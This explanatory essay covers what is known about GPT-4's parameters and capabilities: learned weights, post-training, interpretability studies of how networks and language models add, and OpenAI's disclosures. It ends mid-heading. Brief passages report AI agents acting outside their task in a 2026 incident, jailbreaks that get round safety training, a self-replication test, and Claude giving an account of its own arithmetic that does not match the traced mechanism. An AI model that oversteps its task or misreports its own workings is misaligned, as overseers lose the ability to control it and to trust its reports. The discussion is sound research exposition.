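# What can be known about GPT-4's parameters and capabilities

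## Written rules, learned weights and what knowing a model means

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It takes in images as well as text. The American company OpenAI released it in March 2023, in its chatbot ChatGPT and as a service for programmers. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-5 and GPT-6, and enough time has passed to compare what people said about GPT-4 at the time with what they found out later.

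A model like GPT-4 consists mostly of numbers called parameters, or weights, and a large model has billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, set these numbers by repeatedly making small adjustments to improve the model's predictions on a huge body of text. People know a great deal about this procedure and write a lot of ordinary code around it. Whether that amounts to knowing the model depends on what "knowing" means.

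### A spam filter, written and learned

A programmer who wants to catch junk email can write a rule that marks a message as spam if it contains the word "prize" and the sender is not in the address book. When the filter makes a mistake, the programmer can find the line responsible and change it. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give a similar rule for sorting reviews in their widely used textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*. The rule counts a review as positive if it contains "love", unless "don't" comes just before it. They warn that such rules are fragile because the data change over time and words interact in more ways than anyone can list.

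The other way is to let examples set the numbers. Say the filter counts two things in each message: sales words (x₁) and words to do with the recipient's job (x₂). It then computes a score,

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b,

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights and b, the bias, is a third adjustable number. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1 that the message is spam. All three numbers start at zero, so at first every message gets a probability of 0.5.

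The first training message has three sales words and two job words, and a person has labelled it spam. Training needs a penalty for poor predictions, which engineers call the loss. Here it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the filter gave to the right answer: −ln 0.5, or 0.69. For each weight, the slope of the loss is (prediction − truth) × input. That gives (0.5 − 1) × 3 = −1.5 for w₁, −1.0 for w₂ and −0.5 for b. The update moves each number against its slope, by a tenth of the slope's size:

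- w₁ goes from 0 to 0.15
- w₂ goes from 0 to 0.10
- b goes from 0 to 0.05

The same message now scores 0.70, which makes a probability of 0.67 and a loss of 0.40. (The arithmetic is that of a worked example in Jurafsky and Martin, with spam in place of film reviews.)

The new value of w₂ looks wrong because it is positive, which makes words about the recipient's job count as evidence of spam. Further training data can correct this without a programmer's help. Suppose the next message has no sales words and four job words, and is labelled "legitimate". The filter gives it a 0.61 chance of being spam, and the update lowers w₂ from 0.10 to −0.14, so job words now count as evidence against spam.

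People wrote this filter's two word lists, formula, labels and step size of one tenth, but training produced its two weights, 0.15 and −0.14. Engineers call a setting chosen before training starts, such as the step size, a hyperparameter. Two weights are easy to interpret, but this becomes hard as the number of weights grows.

### Pretraining

Predicting the next word is also a sorting problem, with one class for every word in the vocabulary. Language models predict tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Unlike with the spam filter, nobody supplies the word lists, so training has to find both the useful properties of the text and how much each should count.

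*microgpt*, by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, is a small but complete example. Its 200 lines of Python train a GPT-style model on 32,000 first names. The model's tokens are the 26 letters plus a marker for the beginning and end of a name. Its 4,192 parameters start as small random numbers. It is a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-4, and it handles each letter in four steps.

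1. The program looks up a list of 16 numbers for the letter and another 16 for its position in the name, and adds the two lists together.
2. A step called attention mixes in information from earlier letters. Learned weights determine how much each earlier letter contributes. This is the only place where one position can draw on another.
3. A small two-layer network transforms the result at each position separately.
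4. A last set of weights turns the 16 numbers into 27 scores, one per token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1.

The length of that internal list, 16, is the model's hidden dimension, and like the number of layers it is a hyperparameter. As with the spam filter, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next letter, averaged over the name. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the slope of the loss for all 4,192 parameters at once, and an update adjusts each one slightly. After 1,000 rounds the loss has dropped from about 3.3 to about 2.37, which is equivalent to reducing the uncertainty from a choice among 27 equally likely letters to a choice among 11. The program then produces names such as "karia" and "lenne", although its code contains no rules about vowels, syllables or how names tend to end.

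OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes pretraining, the first and largest stage of GPT-4's training, in the same terms, as training a transformer to predict the next token in public data, such as internet text, and licensed data. What a model must learn to predict well changes with scale. Learning spelling patterns helps it predict a collection of names, but internet text also contains chemistry questions, computer programs and legal arguments, and learning anything that helps predict those lowers the loss. The cognitive scientist Sean Trott makes this point in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, an essay on how much anyone understands about such systems. He treats abilities like sensitivity to grammar, or to what a character in a story knows, as by-products of an objective that includes neither.

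### What post-training changes

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add four more questions, since lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training turns it into a model that responds to requests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers mainly use two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model further on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, they reward some outputs and penalise others. When the rewards reflect people's preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Both methods adjust weights that pretraining has already set.

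GPT-4 is one of the few models whose developer has published a comparison of it before and after post-training. OpenAI found that the base model and the post-trained model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, and concluded that the exam ability came mainly from pretraining. On TruthfulQA, which tests for popular misconceptions, the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and RLHF brought a large improvement. The base model was also well calibrated, meaning that when it put 70% on an answer, it was right roughly 70% of the time, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse. Multiple-choice tests measure a narrow range of abilities, and OpenAI ran them on its own model, but the pattern is hard to explain unless pretraining and post-training change the model in rather different ways.

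It is fair to say that GPT-4 got its abilities from pretraining and its manners from post-training, but in newer models post-training also produces abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing at the time of use. In one newer post-training method, developers give models mathematics or programming problems with checkable answers and reward correct results. In a review of 2025 quoted by Willison (2025), Karpathy wrote that models trained this way begin on their own to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches.

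### The rules that people do write

Systems like ChatGPT do contain rules, contrary to a common claim. All 200 lines of microgpt, for example, are rules. People wrote the tokenizer that cuts text into units, the order of operations inside the network, the loss, the update procedure and the loop that generates new text. In *Karpathy's MicroGPT*, Qu counts six such components and finds the same six in every commercial language model.

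A commercial product adds other components to a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers put filters around a model to block harmful requests or replies. A filter may be a trained classifier, but the instruction to block whatever it flags is an ordinary if-then rule. Developers also write a system prompt, which the model receives before the user's message and which gives instructions about tone, tools and limits, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan, use a browser or run code.

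Some written rules shape a model's weights during training but aren't consulted when it runs. For GPT-4's safety training, OpenAI wrote multiple-choice rubrics for classifying a reply as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive or rambling refusal, a reply with forbidden content, or a safe answer. A copy of GPT-4 graded replies against the rubric, and the grades became rewards. Together with other measures, this cut GPT-4's rate of responding to forbidden requests by 82% compared with GPT-3.5, though OpenAI acknowledged that "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round the training, still worked. Unlike an if-then rule in a filter, which runs every time the program reaches it, a rule turned into rewards leaves a tendency in the weights, and people have to test how far that tendency extends.

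### Two slippery phrases

"Operating parameters" can mean three different things when people talk about a model.

It can mean the weights. These stay fixed while people use the model, unless the developer trains it again.

It can also mean run-time settings, which a user or developer chooses for each use, such as the maximum length of a reply, the system prompt or the temperature. Temperature controls how random the choice of the next token is, without changing any of the weights. The sampling code divides every score by the temperature before softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin give an example with six scores (0.6, 1.1, −1.5, 1.2, 3.2 and −1.1), where the top option gets a probability of 0.74 at a temperature of 1. It would get 0.96 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.45 at a temperature of 2.

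Engineers also use "parameters" in an older sense, to mean the limits within which a machine performs as specified, like the load on a crane or the temperature range of a battery. Language models have a few such limits, such as the maximum amount of text they can take in at once, but no such specification exists for most of what people care about. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), who heads the AI company Anthropic, wrote that one reason some industries hold back from using these models is that developers cannot fully set the limits on their behaviour, which matters wherever a few errors could do serious harm. A complete list of the weights would not fix this, because it would not show when the model will fail.

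"Built in" is more ambiguous, because it has at least five meanings, and people who argue about whether an ability is built into GPT-4 often mean different things by it.

| Sense of "built in" | Where it sits | Example | What would take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded by hand | The program around the weights | The tokenizer's fixed list of tokens | Editing the code |
| Favoured by the architecture | The layout of the network, before any training | Attention gives each token access to earlier ones, so training easily finds ways to copy earlier text | A different design, trained from scratch |
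| Learned in pretraining | The weights | GPT-4's exam scores, about equal before and after RLHF | Different data, or much less training |
| Trained in deliberately afterwards | The weights, after further adjustment | Refusing to explain how to make a dangerous chemical | More training in another direction; sometimes just a clever prompt |
| Supplied at run time | The prompt and the tools | Web search in ChatGPT | Switching off the tool or deleting the prompt |

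The rows overlap a little, because developers can deliberately teach a skill through pretraining data. For example, OpenAI put part of the training set of GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, into GPT-4's pretraining data, and GPT-4 then scored 92% on the test set.

### Grown or designed?

The people who run the training tend to compare it to gardening. Amodei contrasts a language model with a food-delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed it to. When a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it produced one word rather than another. Amodei credits Chris Olah, another founder of Anthropic, with saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener picks the species and puts up a trellis, and the internal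 mechanisms emerge from there.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, used nearly the same words in *An Alien Mind* (2026), calling AI "grown more than designed", the result of repeating a simple optimisation step an enormous number of times. This is a first-hand account, since OpenAI's report lists Pachocki as the overall lead of GPT-4's pretraining. Pachocki also writes that the largest training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them and get harder to interpret as the systems become more capable.

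Developers can reward a model for following a written statement of principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Pachocki's essay says this works well in the average case but can be brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covered. In a 2026 incident involving the company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a boundary against manipulating people but took other actions outside their task, against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. The alternative is to build on good patterns already in the pretraining data, but these may not survive heavy training towards difficult goals. Pachocki writes that OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how training carries over to new situations and is unlikely to have one soon without help from more powerful AI.

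A reasonable reply to all this is that developers choose a model's data, objective and rewards, and the model has no more say in them than a plant has in its soil. *The Cake that is Intelligence and Who Gets to Bake it* (Pranav, Paul and colleagues, 2025) instead compares AI development to baking, in which people source the ingredients, write the recipe, bake the cake, and taste and sell it. *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, goes further and argues that data are never raw and that algorithms mostly retrieve what people have already supplied and defined. The claim about data seems right, but the claim about algorithms is hard to reconcile with models that learn problem-solving strategies by trial and error, where people supplied the problems and the checks but not the strategies.

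The best evidence for the reply may be in Pachocki's own essay. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research by concentrating on it, but had chosen to prioritize automating AI research. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, read this as an admission that companies can steer which abilities improve, at least to some extent, and that they already do.

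Both sides can be right because they are talking about different kinds of control. Developers have real control over the direction of training, but much less over the mechanism that training finds or what else comes with it. For example, OpenAI chose GPT-4's rewards and got the more truthful answers it wanted, but the model's confidence also became a worse guide to its accuracy, which presumably nobody had asked for. Saying that a model was "grown" is therefore a poor excuse for a developer who picked the rewards, although "designed" overstates how well the developer understands the result. Trott has mixed feelings about the "grown" metaphor because it conveys that something is missing in our understanding but not what it is.

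### Five questions about a model

Splitting the question "do we understand GPT-4?" into five narrower ones makes it clearer what is missing. A good answer to one can leave the others unanswered.

Anyone can run microgpt and print all 4,192 of its parameters. Anyone can also inspect the parameters of an open-weight model, because its developer lets people download them. OpenAI keeps GPT-4's weights private, so outsiders see only what the service returns.

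Outsiders can sometimes infer a model's weights from its outputs. If the spam filter were an online service that reported its probabilities precisely, an outsider who knew the formula could recover the entire model with three messages. The probability for an empty message, converted back into a score, gives b. A message with a single sales word gives w₁ + b, and one with a single job word gives w₂ + b, so subtracting b gives each weight. A transformer's weights are vastly harder to recover, but its outputs also carry some information about them.

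Before starting an expensive training run, a developer would like to know what the resulting model will be able to do. Forecasting the model's loss accurately does not guarantee an accurate forecast of whether it will write working programs or pass a law exam.

Tests of a trained model show its behaviour, which is what it does with a particular prompt and settings. Its capability is what it can do given some suitable prompt, tools and computing budget. A model that reliably solves new problems has the capability, but one that fails may only have been prompted badly, so evidence that an ability is absent is always weaker than evidence that it is present. Finding the prompt or extra training that brings out an ability is called elicitation, and it takes skill. For GPT-4's 92% on school mathematics, OpenAI put five worked examples in the prompt and had the model write out its reasoning.

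**Can anyone explain the mechanism?** Robin Hill, a computer scientist at the University of Wyoming, doubts that the question makes much sense. In *Bigger than a Blackbox* (2023), Hill argued that people know exactly how deep learning works, since every operation is in the program. They lack a translation into familiar concepts, and Hill sees no reason to expect one. For example, Hill sees no reason why a network that recognises dogs should have a part that stands for "wet nose", when people themselves may be going by the gait or the tilt of the head.

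Hill is right that the arithmetic is no secret and that we shouldn't assume a network uses our categories, but an explanation can be useful without using them. Trott describes the gap as one between levels. Researchers know the general job of each type of component and, for an open-weight model, every multiplication, but they need further experiments to learn which components produce which behaviour. Someone who can see all 4,192 of microgpt's parameters is in the same position when the program prints "karia". A good explanation would identify the weights responsible and predict what the program would print if they were changed, and anyone could test that prediction by changing them.

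## A small network that learned to add

For at least one transformer, researchers can identify the weights behind an ability and predict what changing them will do. The network is tiny compared with GPT-4 and only does addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it and then studied how it gets its answers.

The task was addition modulo 113, which is ordinary addition except that the count goes back to 0 after 112. For example, 100 + 50 makes 37, because 150 is 37 more than 113. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. The network received each number as an arbitrary label, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4, or that the labels stand for quantities.

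The network has one attention step followed by a block of 512 neurons (units that each compute one number from their inputs), and its hidden dimension is 128. These sizes give it roughly 227,000 parameters, over fifty times as many as microgpt.

The network first memorised the training pairs, soon getting all of them right while still doing badly on the others. An engineer who saw those scores might reasonably have stopped training. But after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking", and Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. Memorising the training pairs doesn't help with new ones, so the network must have learned a method that works for any pair.

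### Friday plus four days

The method uses circles and is easiest to follow with a modulus of 7, as in the days of the week. If the days are numbered from Sunday (0) to Saturday (6), finding the day four days after Friday means adding 5 + 4 modulo 7.

1. Seven equal steps round a circle are 51.4° each, so 5 sits at 257.1° and 4 sits at 205.7°. The network stores each position as a cosine and a sine, which are its horizontal and vertical coordinates. For 5 these are (−0.22, −0.97), and for 4 they are (−0.90, −0.43).
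2. Two identities from school trigonometry turn these four numbers into the coordinates of the combined angle. The first, cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, gives −0.22. The second, sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y, gives 0.97. This is the point at 102.9°, where Tuesday (2) sits. Nine steps round the circle end in the same place as two, so the wrap-around takes care of itself.
3. The output weights compare this point with the position of every possible answer. An answer's score is the cosine of the angle between the two, which is 1 for a perfect match and lower for anything else.
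4. The same thing happens on a second circle, where each number moves round two places at a time instead of one, and the network adds up the scores.

| Possible answer | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday (0) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| Monday (1) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **Tuesday (2)** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| Wednesday (3) | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| Thursday (4) | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
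| Friday (5) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| Saturday (6) | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

Tuesday has the highest score on the first circle alone, but Monday and Wednesday are fairly close. The second circle places them farther from Tuesday, which increases Tuesday's lead from 0.38 to 1.60.

With 113 possible answers, a single circle leaves far less room between them. The network of Nanda and colleagues uses five circles, on which each number moves round 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 places at a time. These five values are its frequencies. For inputs a and b, the score of an answer c is close to a weighted sum of

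cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

over the five frequencies k. On the circle with frequency 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. On the circle with frequency 35 it scores −0.990, which rules it out.

Attention can do the multiplication in step 2. In two of the network's four attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), the amount of attention to each number rises and falls like a wave as that number changes. The head multiplies the wave it carries by this amount, which gives products like cos x cos y.

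### Taking the circles away

Anyone who looks for waves among 227,000 numbers may well find some, so the account needed testing. Nanda and colleagues used a Fourier transform, a standard calculation that splits any pattern into waves of different frequencies. A modulus of 113 gives 56 distinct frequencies. If the account is right, only five of them should matter.

The researchers removed frequencies from the network's output scores one at a time. Removing any of the five raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. They also tested the ten directions in the neurons' activity that the output weights use to compute the answer, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies.

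| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the neurons' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Remove only those ten directions | 5.27 |
| For comparison: guessing evenly among 113 answers | 4.73 |

Without those ten directions, the network does worse than blind guessing. With only those directions, it does slightly better than the full network, so the rest seems to be noise. This is much stronger evidence for the account than finding the waves, because it tested a prediction that could easily have failed. The account is still incomplete, since a formula with a single frequency fits 433 of the 512 neurons well and the other 79 less well.

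Removing the five frequencies also helps to explain the sudden jump. Nanda and colleagues did this to copies of the network saved earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes it made little difference, because the network's answers came from memorised examples. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes it hurt performance more and more, so the network was already partly using the circles, even though its test score had barely moved. The score jumped only in the next stage, when the network lost what it had memorised. The probable cause is weight decay, a training rule that repeatedly shrinks all the weights a little, because the circles solve the task with smaller weights than memorising does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the jump.

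So the ability grew gradually, but the test score didn't show it. Researchers must know the finished method before they can make these measurements. Nanda and colleagues say they have no general way to predict when such a jump will come.

### The clock and the pizza

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four used circles, but with three or four frequencies instead of five. Each network had its own set of frequencies, though nothing in the task favours one set over another. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

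Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported a bigger difference in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and found two methods. One was the method above, which they named the clock. The other, which they named the pizza, works inside the circle.

On a clock face, the point halfway between 1 and 5 lies on the line from the centre to 3. The point halfway between 2 and 4 is on that line too, and so is the point halfway between 7 and 11, if the line continues through the centre to 9. All three pairs add up to 6 on a clock. Every possible sum has its own line through the centre, so a network can add two numbers by averaging their positions and finding the line nearest to the result.

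With a single circle, the pizza method fails for numbers that are opposite each other on the clock. The point halfway between 12 and 6 is the centre, and so is the point halfway between 1 and 7, although the two sums are different. A pizza network compensates by using several circles, each of which fails on different pairs. When Zhong and colleagues reduced one network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, and with three circles it got 91.4%. The complete network got every sum right, as the clock networks did, so they could not be distinguished by checking their answers.

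Which method a network learned depended on its design. The pizza method doesn't use the multiplication that attention provides. As Zhong and colleagues turned attention down, networks switched quite sharply from clock to pizza, and wider networks switched sooner. With normal attention and a very wide network, they got a pizza only "after several tries", which suggests that the random starting weights can also matter. Many networks used neither method. By a strict definition, only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. The others formed lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues left for future study.

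Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute the distinction between the clock and the pizza. They downloaded the clock network and the pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published and looked at all the neurons sharing a frequency together, instead of one at a time. In both networks, the activity of these neurons formed the same flat disc, the shape you get from adding two positions together, as the pizza does. They found similar results in hundreds of newly trained networks, and conclude that the clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally. A related paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), accepts that clocks and pizzas differ at a low level but finds that both carry out the same procedure at a more abstract level.

 

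Two groups examined the same files and could see every parameter, but they still disagreed about whether the networks use one method or two. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail should count as "the method". Either way, the networks differ in the frequencies they use, and some have no circles. A full description of the task, the data and the architecture may therefore not be enough to determine what a network will learn. Adding the random starting weights would be enough in principle, but usually someone has to train the network and examine it to find out.

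Theory is beginning to explain the simplest networks. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), frequencies compete inside each neuron, and the starting weights decide which one wins. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training produces waves at all, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training data.

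### Addition in language models

A network trained only on sums has little else to learn. Language models learn addition from general text, along with everything else, so it was not obvious that they would add in a similar way.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open-weight models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. On all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, GPT-J scored 80.5%, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. All three models represent a number partly as a position on each of four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and partly as a position along a line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase. The circle that repeats every 10 numbers tracks the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 separates odd from even.

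To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum and reduced its internal activity for the first number, a list of 4,096 values, to nine helix coordinates. They then pasted the result into a run on a different sum. This pushed the output towards the first sum's answer about 86% as much as pasting in the full activity did. They also found that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the two numbers together, layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer.

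The researchers could not find the exact step that combines the two helices. They suspect it uses the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate them, and they think models may use several methods at once. The helix also explained less about some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) confirmed that Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle. But to work out "six months after August", they found, the model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February, rather than moving round the circle as the small network would. When they copied the relevant activity from this question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114.

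Much of the adding depends on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The model uses the same 28 for months, weekdays, hours and plain sums. Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, calls this an efficient reuse of machinery in its plain-language account, *a geometric calculator*. Switching these neurons off cut accuracy on plain sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%.

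Knowing the mechanism also helps to locate mistakes. Llama often gets questions like "twenty months after October" wrong. Feucht and colleagues ran tests on month questions that the model had answered wrongly, and found that in 63% of the tests it had computed the correct sum, such as 30, but failed to turn it into the right month. A test score would show only that the answer was wrong. Feucht and colleagues caution that other models may not work this way, and *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) says there is still no unified understanding of how language models do arithmetic.

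### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied addition in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a more readable stand-in for parts of the model, built from 30 million features, which are directions in internal activity that tend to correspond to recognisable concepts. They then traced which features influenced an answer and checked the result by changing features in the real model. A companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, describes the method in detail.

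For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One is approximate. Features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other deals only with last digits. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit feature was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a list of academic references, the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature does the adding, since it had the same effect in a different kind of text.

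These two paths may be another view of what Kantamneni and Tegmark found. A last-digit feature resembles a position on a circle that repeats every 10 numbers, and a rough size resembles a position along a line. But the studies used different models and tools, and neither tested the connection.

Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their picture is partial. Their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to present the successes.

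### What Claude says it did

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught at school, but it doesn't match the two paths the researchers had traced. They found the same two paths again in this longer conversation.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition separately. Its training text contains many explanations of how to carry the 1, and it learned to produce similar ones. It learned its own method of adding through weight adjustments that improved its predictions, and no text described that method. Its explanation would be a good answer to "how do people add 36 and 59?", so it would be a stretch to call this lying.

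The trace covers how the model arrived at 95, not how it arrived at the explanation. It gives strong reason to think the explanation is wrong, but doesn't show where the explanation came from. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model explains itself in a separate computation after it has answered, and that this computation isn't guaranteed to draw on whatever produced the answer. Reading more explanations can't show whether it does, because if an explanation leaves out a real cause, the text looks the same whether the model ignored that cause while explaining or used it without mentioning it.

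Perhaps training could fix this. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) tests whether models can learn to describe their own internal mechanisms, and whether they do so better than other models trained to explain them. Several studies of this kind have concluded that models have special access to themselves. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) questions that conclusion, arguing that a model can interpret its own internal activity more easily because the activity is already in the format it works with, whereas another model needs a translation. This advantage could still be useful, but it would not be introspection in the psychological sense.

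For now, a model's account of its own method, GPT-4's included, is a claim to check against other evidence.

### An ability that nobody wrote

People chose the small network's modulus, training pairs, architecture and weight decay, but nobody programmed it to use cosines. Nanda and colleagues had to work out its method from the trained weights. The network's ability to add occupies ten identifiable directions, and removing them destroys that ability.

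Such an ability can fairly be called "built in" if that means the weights contain a mechanism precise enough to test. The phrase would mislead if it suggested that someone put the mechanism there on purpose, or that every network with the same ability must contain the same mechanism. Addition in Llama meets this standard less fully, since researchers can damage it by switching off 28 neurons but can't yet follow every step.

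Explaining one skill in a network of 227,000 parameters took a great deal of manual work, and Nanda and colleagues say that larger models would need more automated methods. Addition is also unusually easy to study, because the right answer is always known and researchers can try every possible input. For a skill like writing a legal argument, nobody can list every input or say in advance what structures would play the role that waves and circles play in addition.

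## What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-4

Outsiders do not have GPT-4's weights, training data or training code, all of which the researchers who decoded the addition network had. OpenAI published a technical report of about 100 pages on 14 March 2023, the day it released GPT-4, with a safety document called a system card attached. In the report, OpenAI said it would give no details of GPT-4's architecture (including its size), hardware, amount of computing, dataset construction or training method.

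Most of what people have since repeated about those matters comes from leaks.

| | Official | Reported but unconfirmed | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | A transformer that predicts the next token | A mixture of 8 or 16 "experts" | The actual layout |
| Size | Nothing | 1 trillion parameters, later about 1.8 trillion | The actual count |
| Training data | Public and licensed data, mostly from before September 2021; part of the GSM-8K and MATH training sets; some of BIG-bench, by accident | About 13 trillion tokens | The sources, their proportions and who sold the licences |
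| Hardware and computing | Microsoft's Azure cloud; training finished in August 2022 | About 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days | The actual amounts and the cost |
| Post-training | Human feedback, plus rewards based on written rubrics | Little | The examples, the ratings and most of the rubrics |
| Abilities | Scores on dozens of exams and benchmarks | Not applicable | How far familiar questions raised them |
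| Safety testing | More than 50 outside experts; a test of self-replication | Not applicable | Most of the detailed results |

OpenAI has added the odd detail since. A later paper, for example, mentioned chess games in the pretraining data.

### Scores, and what the model had already seen

OpenAI published many test results for GPT-4. The model scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the test for new American lawyers, which OpenAI said placed it in the top 10% of test takers. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. OpenAI also published poor results. GPT-4 solved 3 of 45 hard programming problems from the site LeetCode, and it scored 30 out of 150 on the AMC 10, a mathematics contest for schoolchildren, slightly worse than GPT-3.5.

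The percentile OpenAI reported for GPT-4's bar exam score depends on the choice of comparison group, which is open to dispute. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Eric Martínez (2024) compared the same score of 298 with those of first-time test takers and estimated that GPT-4 did better than about 62% of them.

Exam scores can be misleading if the questions were in the model's training data. To check for this, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the text, picked three random 50-character pieces of each question and searched the pretraining data for them. It then recalculated each exam score without the matching questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

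The results are fairly reassuring. On the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, 39% of the questions appeared in the training data, but GPT-4 got 64% of those right, compared with 84% of the others. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, 25% appeared in the training data, and removing them lowered the score from 67.0% to 65.6%.

But a search for exact strings misses reworded questions, as OpenAI acknowledged, and the company did not check the post-training data. *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2023) describes a cruder test by the engineer Horace He. GPT-4 solved all ten easy problems from before 2021 on the programming site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. OpenAI's own results are consistent with this. It ran GPT-4 on ten recent Codeforces contests, found no matches in the training data, and reported that the model solved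 no problems in about half of the simulations.

OpenAI also disclosed that it had deliberately included parts of the training sets of GSM-8K and MATH, another collection of mathematics problems, in GPT-4's training data. It therefore advised readers to treat the 92% on GSM-8K as something between a result on unfamiliar material and the result of training for that specific test. Portions of BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks by many researchers, got into the training data by accident, so OpenAI left that benchmark out of its results. The BIG-bench files contain a marker that lets developers filter them out. Since some of them got through anyway, it's hard to be confident that tests without a marker were kept out.

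OpenAI could settle many of these questions by letting outsiders search the data. Otherwise, they have to trust OpenAI's own search or look for indirect signs, as He did.

### The system card

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* gives August 2022 as the date GPT-4 finished training, seven months before its release. OpenAI spent much of those seven months testing and adjusting the model. More than 50 outside experts, in fields such as chemistry, cybersecurity, nuclear risk and law, tried to provoke harmful or mistaken behaviour.

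The GPT-4 System Card describes two versions of the model. "GPT-4-early" was trained to follow instructions but had minimal safety training, while "GPT-4-launch" had the additional training given to the public version. OpenAI often used the early version to describe risks because it shows how the model behaves with few safety measures. The Alignment Research Center, a research group, also ran a preliminary test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources on its own, and concluded that it probably could not yet.

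OpenAI called the card "not comprehensive", said that it had hand-picked the examples, and noted that most of the experts had ties to English-speaking, Western countries. The card did not cover image inputs or fine-tuning by customers. The experts found the base model hard to use, so the card concentrates on the two tuned versions. That focus was sensible for studying a product, but it makes the card weak evidence about what the base model could do with better elicitation.

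### Two reasons for withholding the rest

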